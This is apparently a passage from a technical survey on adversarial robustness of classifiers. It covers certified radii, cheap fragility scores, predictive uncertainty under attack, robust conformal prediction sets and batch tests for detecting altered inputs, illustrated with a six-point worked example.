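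The bound loosens as the budget grows because it assumes every point is as fragile as the most fragile one. At a budget of 0.25, it allows an error rate of 50%. The true worst case is 36%, because once the opponent has moved all the mass at 4 and 5, it has to move the less fragile points at 1 and 8.

For real networks, Chu replaces $\Delta$ with a looser quantity that can be computed layer by layer, including for attention layers. In a regression experiment, this quantity gave tighter bounds than Lipschitz constants did.

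*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) fixes only the mean and covariance of the inputs and allows every distribution that has them. It considers the average outcome in the worst tail, such as the worst 5% of cases. The guarantee is cautious because it uses so little information about the inputs. Class A in the six-point example has a mean of 1.67 and a standard deviation of 1.70. For a single number, the worst-case average of the top share $q$ is the mean plus $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ standard deviations. At $q = 5\%$ this is about 9.1, far above the threshold of 4.5, and it stays below the threshold only if $q$ is at least about 26%. The method is also limited to small networks, because its optimisation problem uses a matrix with a row for every unit in the network.

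### Do cheap scores agree with certified radii?

A developer with a margin, density ratio or CLEVER score for every point would like to know whether certified radii would rank the points in the same order. Comparisons with Reluplex and with validated constants show that CLEVER can be close to the true value on average, but two scores with the same average can rank the points quite differently. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari checked the ranking from their paraphrase scores, but they compared it with the distances to the nearest flips they found, which are only upper limits on the distances to the true nearest flips.

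A fragility score's correlation with certified radii can also be misleading. If the certificate divides every margin by the same constant, its rank correlation with the margin is 1 by construction, even if both order the points wrongly. If the certificate comes from randomized smoothing, the most robust points tie at the same radius, and the order applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the original one. And if the certified bound is looser for some points than for others, a score that takes little compute may order those points more accurately than the certificate does.

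A fairer test uses both bounds and counts only the pairs of points whose order they prove. In the table at the start of this section, those are the 8 of 15 pairs that match one of the points at 4 and 5 with one of the other four. If a score reverses one of these pairs, the error is certain. The remaining pairs can't count for or against any score until tighter bounds prove their order.

### Using scores and certificates together

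Scores that are quick to compute are most useful for deciding how to allocate computing time. At 2.7 minutes per image, verifying 10,000 images would take 19 days on one machine. If an attack has changed an image's predicted label within the required radius $\epsilon$, that image can be skipped because it cannot be certified at that radius. Among the rest, images with small margins or high density ratios are the most likely to fail, so a developer looking for failures should verify them first. This selection overstates the failure rate, so estimating certified accuracy still requires a random sample.

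The gap between the two limits shows where the analysis is weak. For the point at 4, the attack found a change of size 0.89, while the certificate gave a radius of 0.25. Either the attack missed a shorter change or the bound is loose. An attack that also changes $t$ would find a change of size 0.25, which would show that the first attack missed it. If stronger attacks don't close a gap, it may be worth computing a tighter local constant for that point.

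A system can also use certified radii to decide when to abstain. Suppose an attacker can change an input by at most $\epsilon$, and the system answers only when the input it receives has a certified radius above $\epsilon$. The original input lies within $\epsilon$ of the received one, so whenever the system answers, both inputs have the same prediction. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the relation between margin and Lipschitz constant to build a detector for existing classifiers.

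With $\epsilon = 0.3$ in the six-point example, the system abstains on the points at 4 and 5, which each have a radius of 0.25, and answers on the other four. An attacker can push the point at 4 as far as 4.6, which is on class B's side of the threshold. The radius there is only 0.05, so the system abstains instead of answering B. The attacker can still force an abstention on any input with a radius of 0.6 or less, but the other four points all have larger radii.

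The rule protects only against changes within $\epsilon$, and it needs a proven radius. If it used a CLEVER estimate instead, the system would answer on some inputs it should refuse, and those with masked gradients would look safest.

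## Predictive uncertainty when the input is attacked

Computing a certified radius for every input is slow, so systems often decide when to abstain using the model's own uncertainty, which takes little more computation than the prediction. This works under attack only if uncertainty is high at fragile points and the attacker can't easily change it.

### Four uncertainty scores

A head usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the probability $p_j$ of class $j$ proportional to $e^{s_j}$. *Confidence* is the highest of these probabilities. With two classes and a margin of $m$, it equals $1/(1+e^{-m})$. *Entropy*, $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, uses the probabilities of all classes. It is 0 when one class has probability 1, and it is highest when all classes are equally likely, where it equals the logarithm of the number of classes.

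| Embedding | Confidence | Entropy | Minimum perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 73.1% | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 8 | 99.91% | 0.007 | 3.5 |
| 0 and 9 | 99.99% | 0.001 | 4.5 |
| 12 (new) | 99.99997% | 0.000005 | 7.5 |

Both scores rank these inputs as the minimum perturbation does, as expected with two classes and a linear head.

*Ensemble disagreement* measures how much predictions vary across networks that differ only in their random seeds. If one network puts the threshold at 4.2 and another at 4.8, they give class A probabilities of 60% and 83% at 4, but 99.8% and 99.95% at 1. Disagreement is therefore higher at 4, the fragile point. It can miss a weakness that only the deployed network has, such as the pocket of class B near 0, because the networks may all agree at 0.

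A *distance-aware* score also reflects how far an embedding lies from the training data. Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, estimate the density $p(z)$ of the training embeddings, rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, and multiply every class score by it:

$$p_j \propto e^{\,p(z)\,s_j(z)}.$$

The density approaches zero far from the data, so the probabilities become equal. Bui and Liu estimate the density with a neural network, but a kernel density estimate with a bandwidth of 2 shows the effect on the six-point example. Confidence falls from 99.99997% to 94% at 12 and to almost exactly 50% at 20, while at 4 it stays at 73%.

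An input at 20 is 15.5 from the threshold, so the least confident prediction here is also the hardest to flip. The density factor rescales all of an input's scores equally, so it changes the confidence of every prediction but not the smallest perturbation that would flip it, unless the developer retrains the head afterwards, as Bui and Liu do. They designed the method for data that differ from the training set, where unfamiliarity matters more than distance to a boundary.

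Density-Softmax also trains the encoder with a penalty that pushes the length of its gradients towards 1. This may make the encoder less sensitive to small changes in the input, but the penalty applies only to training inputs and doesn't guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1 elsewhere.

### A confident prediction beside a boundary

Like the margin, confidence depends on the scale of the scores as well as on the point's distance from the threshold. If the head in the six-point example multiplied its scores by ten, confidence at 4 would rise from 73.1% to 99.995%, but the point would still be 0.5 from the threshold.

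With more than two classes, ranking points by confidence can put them in the wrong order of fragility, even within a single model. Suppose one point's top class has a logit 6 higher than the only other plausible class, and the weight vectors of those two classes differ by a vector of length 12. The point's confidence is 99.8% and its minimum perturbation is $6/12 = 0.5$. For another point, the gap is 2 to a different class and the weight difference has length 1, so its confidence is 88% and its minimum perturbation is 2. A system that abstains below 90% would send the second point to a person and accept the first, even though the first is four times as close to a boundary.

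Raina and Gales's detector and Han and colleagues' noise estimates, described earlier, both found their target points better than confidence did, with some exceptions on CIFAR-10. Direct evidence about minimum perturbations is scarcer for the other three scores, and the tests below mostly measure how well a score finds errors, altered inputs or unfamiliar inputs.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) compares softmax confidence with a *consistency score*, which measures how stable a prediction is under six mild changes to the image, such as a small rotation or added noise. On clean images, confidence was better at finding misclassified inputs in every family of models. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, the AUC of confidence was 0.057 higher, and the consistency score needed 8 to 15 times as much computation.

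The result reversed under attack. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255, the consistency score separated clean from attacked images with an AUC of 0.83, while confidence had an AUC of 0.37. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the model was usually more confident about the attacked images than about the clean ones.

This is because PGD searches for the highest loss within the budget, not the nearest label flip. Moving the point at 4 to 4.6 changes its predicted label to class B with only 55% confidence, but moving it to 7 raises that confidence to 99.3%. Low confidence may reveal an attack that barely crosses the boundary, but a larger budget lets the attacker move the point past the uncertain region. Kalita and Singh found that attackers can also evade consistency checks by optimising for stable predictions, though such attacks succeed much less often.

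### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

An attacker may want to change a model's uncertainty without changing the predicted label. Making a wrong prediction look certain can get it past human review, and making many correct predictions look doubtful can overwhelm the reviewers.

*On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller et al., 2025) measures each input's *uncertainty span*, which is the highest entropy an attacker can produce within the perturbation budget minus the lowest. An over-confidence attack lowers the entropy by making the predicted class more probable, which normally preserves the label. An under-confidence attack raises the entropy by making the class probabilities more equal.

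With two classes, entropy is highest on the decision boundary, so an under-confidence attack can reach the maximum only if the point's minimum perturbation is within the budget. In the six-point example, an embedding budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move the entropy at 4 anywhere between 0.37 and the maximum of 0.69, but at 1 only between 0.003 and 0.017. In this example, points with a wider entropy range are more fragile.

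Ledda and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training also protects the uncertainty estimate, without a special defence. Their theory considers two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium with the attacker. Suppose class A is correct 90% of the time at some input, and an attacker can shift the model's probability by 0.2. Standard training would learn a probability of 0.9. Adversarial training would learn

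$$0.9 - 0.2 \times (2 \times 0.9 - 1) = 0.74.$$

The robust model is underconfident, so its entropy starts higher and an attacker has to lower it further to make the model look certain. The span may still be large, because entropy that starts higher can also fall further.

The evaluation covered 23 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench on 8,000 images per dataset, with $L_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 for the CIFAR-10 models, out of a possible 2.30, and from 1.35 to 2.27 for the ImageNet models, out of a possible 6.91. These ranges exclude one CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were unreliable.

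Before the attack, 21 of the 23 models were underconfident, meaning their accuracy exceeded their confidence. (The printed formula for this gap has the opposite sign to the reported results.) The over-confidence attack made five of the 15 CIFAR-10 models overconfident, but by at most 6 percentage points. Four of the eight ImageNet models became overconfident by 12 to 28 points.

All 23 classifiers were defended, so these results don't show how much adversarial training helped. The only direct comparison was between two networks that label every pixel of an image. The average span was 2.64 for the undefended network and 0.25 for the adversarially trained one, out of a possible 3.04. The two networks also had different architectures, so this large difference may not be due to adversarial training alone.

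A small span can also come from low confidence alone. Five of the CIFAR-10 models show the problem:

| Model | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy minus confidence | Average span |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.5% | 39 points | 0.34 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.1% | 27 points | 0.37 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 66.1% | 9 points | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.3% | 9 points | 0.82 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.9% | 15 points | 0.92 |

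The ResNet-18 has the smallest span but one of the lowest accuracies under attack. Across the 14 CIFAR-10 models with reliable results, ranking by smallest span correlates at 0.44 with ranking by accuracy under attack and at 0.84 with ranking by underconfidence. Dividing a model's scores by a hundred would shrink its spans to almost nothing without changing any prediction. A fair comparison would first rescale each model's scores so that all the models are equally well calibrated.

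Ledda and colleagues also tested whether entropy could still flag unfamiliar images, taken from ten CIFAR-100 classes, after an over-confidence attack. For five of the six models, the AUC fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, the WideResNet-28-10 with the largest span, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so predictions on unfamiliar images usually had lower entropy than predictions on familiar ones.

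### Prediction sets and the raised threshold

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of labels instead of a single label with a probability. The analyst chooses a score $S(x, y)$ that is high when label $y$ fits input $x$ badly, and computes it for the true labels of $n$ held-out calibration points. For an error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold $\tau$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of these scores. The prediction set for a new input contains every label that scores at most $\tau$.

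If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration points, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any rank among their scores. The prediction set therefore contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee, called *coverage*, doesn't require the model to be accurate or well calibrated.

An attack breaks the argument because it alters the new input but not the calibration points. If the true label scores 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, an attack that raises the score to 0.6 removes it from the prediction set. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) recounts that Gendler and colleagues demonstrated this failure for $L_2$ attacks in 2022.

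The correction raises the threshold $\tau$ by $M$, the most that any change within the budget can raise the score. A true label that scored at most $\tau$ before the attack scores at most $\tau + M$ after it, so it stays in the prediction set.

Suppose three labels score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.75, the threshold is 0.5, and an attack can change any score by at most 0.15. The ordinary set contains only the first label. Raising the threshold by 0.15, to 0.65, adds the second.

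The growth of the set measures fragility, because it shows that an attacker could have hidden another plausible label. It doesn't prove that the prediction can flip. The first two scores are 0.4 apart, and changing each by 0.15 closes at most 0.3 of that gap. Growth can also miss a very fragile point. If the top two labels score 0.48 and 0.49, both are already in the ordinary set, so the set doesn't grow, though a tiny change could reverse their order. A more informative measure is the smallest $M$ at which the set contains at least two labels, which is 0.1 for the first input and 0 for the second.

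For the six-point example, let the score be $z - 4.5$ for class A and $4.5 - z$ for class B. With the six points as calibration data, a threshold of −0.5 gives 6/7 (86%) coverage. The encoder's Lipschitz constant is 2, so an input budget of $\epsilon$ raises the threshold by $2\epsilon$. New inputs at 4 and 5 get a second label at a budget of 0.5, those at 1 and 8 at 2, and those at 0 and 9 at 2.5. Each budget is 0.25 larger than the point's certified radius, so both measures rank the points in the same order.

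### From ten thousand noisy copies to one

For a deep network, $M$ is hard to find. Gendler and colleagues' method, RSCP, averages the score over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and applies $\Phi^{-1}$ to the result. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains that the transformed score has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$, so $M = \epsilon/\sigma$ for any network. Because RSCP gives every input the same $M$, the growth of a prediction set depends only on the input's smoothed scores and provides no further information about how sensitive the network is near that input.

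RSCP's guarantee did not account for the error from estimating the average with a finite number of noisy copies. RSCP+ corrects this, but *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that the correction often produces trivial sets, which rule nothing out. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* made the sets smaller by transforming the scores after training and by taking the robust sets into account when training the model.

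Later methods use more information about the noisy scores. CAS, from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024), bounds the score using its whole distribution under noise, not just its average. BinCP, from *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), needs only one quantile of that distribution. RCP1, from *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025), uses only one noisy copy. The comparisons below come from the RCP1 paper, except for the set size for RSCP+.

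| Method | Noisy copies per input | Size of the sets |
|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ | About 10,000 | Often trivial |
| CAS | About 10,000 | Smaller than RSCP+ |
| BinCP | About 200 | Same as CAS |
| RCP1 | 1 | Similar to BinCP with 64 to 128 copies |

RCP1 bounds the coverage instead of each score. If the sets cover the true label with probability $\beta$ under noise, they cover it with probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\beta) - r/\sigma)$ under an attack of $L_2$ size $r$. To guarantee 90% coverage under attack with $r = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the analyst calibrates for $\Phi(1.28 + 0.5) = 96.3\%$. Zargarbashi and colleagues estimate that processing 5,000 ImageNet images with a large model takes under three minutes with one noisy copy per image and almost six hours with 128.

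RCP1 is less suitable for ranking points because its prediction set for a given image varies more from one draw of the noise to the next than BinCP's does. Its guarantee is also an average over the noise, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it. Earlier methods guarantee that if the set for a clean input contains the true label, the robust set for the attacked input does too.

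Other methods avoid noise. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) bounds the scores with the network's Lipschitz constant, and *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* uses verification software. Both need one pass per input, but Zargarbashi and colleagues put the radii for these methods at around 0.02, compared with 0.25 for smoothing. At those radii on CIFAR-10, RCP1 produced smaller sets than either method. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes proxy certificates that take less computation. Their guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over inputs and not for each one.

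Kalita and Singh apply the same kind of calibration directly to flips. For each calibration image, they measure how far the six mild changes move the vector of class scores, and multiply the largest movement by $\sqrt{2}$. They set the threshold at a high quantile of these values and certify any image whose margin exceeds it. The probability that an image is certified and still flips is at most a chosen level $\beta$, and this bound held in all 84 test runs.

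Under this guarantee, up to a quarter of the certified images could still flip if $\beta$ is 5% and only 20% of images get a certificate. The guarantee also covers only the six changes, so it gives no protection against an attacker who searches for the worst possible change.

Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage can still be too large to be useful. For example, a set that contains every label always covers the true one. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack designed to make the set as large as possible.

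### Certified bounds on confidence and calibration

Smoothing can also bound the confidence itself. If the smoothed model gives a class the probability $g$, then for any input change of $L_2$ size at most $\epsilon$, *COLEP* (2024) shows that the probability stays between

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(g) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(g) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

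With $\epsilon = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a confidence of 80% can fall to 63.4% or rise to 91.0%. The bounds depend only on $g$, so they can't be used to find a fragile point that can't already be found from the smoothed confidence.

Bounds on confidence lead to a bound on *calibration*, which compares confidence with accuracy. To compute the usual calibration error, we group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a smoothed model is 80% confident about each of 100 inputs and gets 80 of them right, its calibration error is zero. An attack within the budget above can't change any predicted label, because every confidence stays over 50%.

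Calibration can still collapse. An attacker who knows which predictions are wrong could lower confidence in the 80 correct ones to 63.4% and raise it in the 20 wrong ones to 91.0%. The first group is always right, so its gap is 36.6 points. The second is always wrong, so its gap is 91.0 points. The calibration error becomes

$$0.8 \times 36.6 + 0.2 \times 91.0 \approx 47.5 \text{ points}.$$

The calibration error has a certified upper bound of 47.5 points under any attack within the budget. The actual error may be smaller, because an attacker may not be able to reach both limits on this network. An attacker who couldn't tell right predictions from wrong ones could cause an average error of at most about 17 points. A proof that the labels are stable is therefore little evidence that the confidences will still be useful under attack.

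### Testing a batch for a shift in uncertainty

Another approach looks for signs that someone has already altered the inputs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings from the layer before the output to compare a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. Unlike the density-based detectors described earlier, which score one input at a time, USAD gives one answer for the whole batch.

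The test computes a statistic for how much the two sets of images differ. It then pools the images, splits them at random many times and recomputes the statistic for each split. The test raises an alarm if the original value is higher than all but a share $\alpha$ of the recomputed values. This limits the false-alarm rate on clean batches to about $\alpha$.

Earlier tests of this kind used the maximum mean discrepancy, which mainly responds to changes in the average embedding. Zhou and colleagues found that one such test detected 91% of attacked batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20. USAD instead combines *variance discrepancy*, which compares how spread out the embeddings are in the two sets, with *perturbation-based covariance discrepancy*, which adds Gaussian noise to the images and compares how the embeddings change. The second measure is useful because attacked images often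 lie close to a boundary or depend on unstable features.

At an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255, USAD detected almost every attacked batch of ten images and beat the earlier tests by at least 24.8%. Zhou and colleagues report that it also beat them when as few as 20% of the images in a batch were attacked.

Attacks don't always change spread in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues found that attacked images had more varied embeddings than clean ones. In *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that attacks made the average feature values vary less between images. Both results can be right, because they measure spread differently and the second comes from a network trained to resist attack. USAD allows for a change in either direction, but anyone who treats high variance as a sign of attack could miss attacks on some networks.

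An alarm doesn't identify the altered images. If an attacker has changed two images in a batch of ten, someone still has to inspect all ten. An alarm also doesn't prove that there was an attack, because a new camera or different weather can change the embeddings too. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless shifts may trigger the test.

A more basic limit of using USAD to find fragile points is that it tests whether someone has altered the inputs, not how easily someone could alter them. The clean point at 4 is one of the two most fragile in the six-point example, but it belongs to the reference data, so there is no alteration for the test to detect. An attacker can also flip it by moving its embedding only a little over 0.5, so a minimal attack on the most fragile points may change a batch's spread the least.
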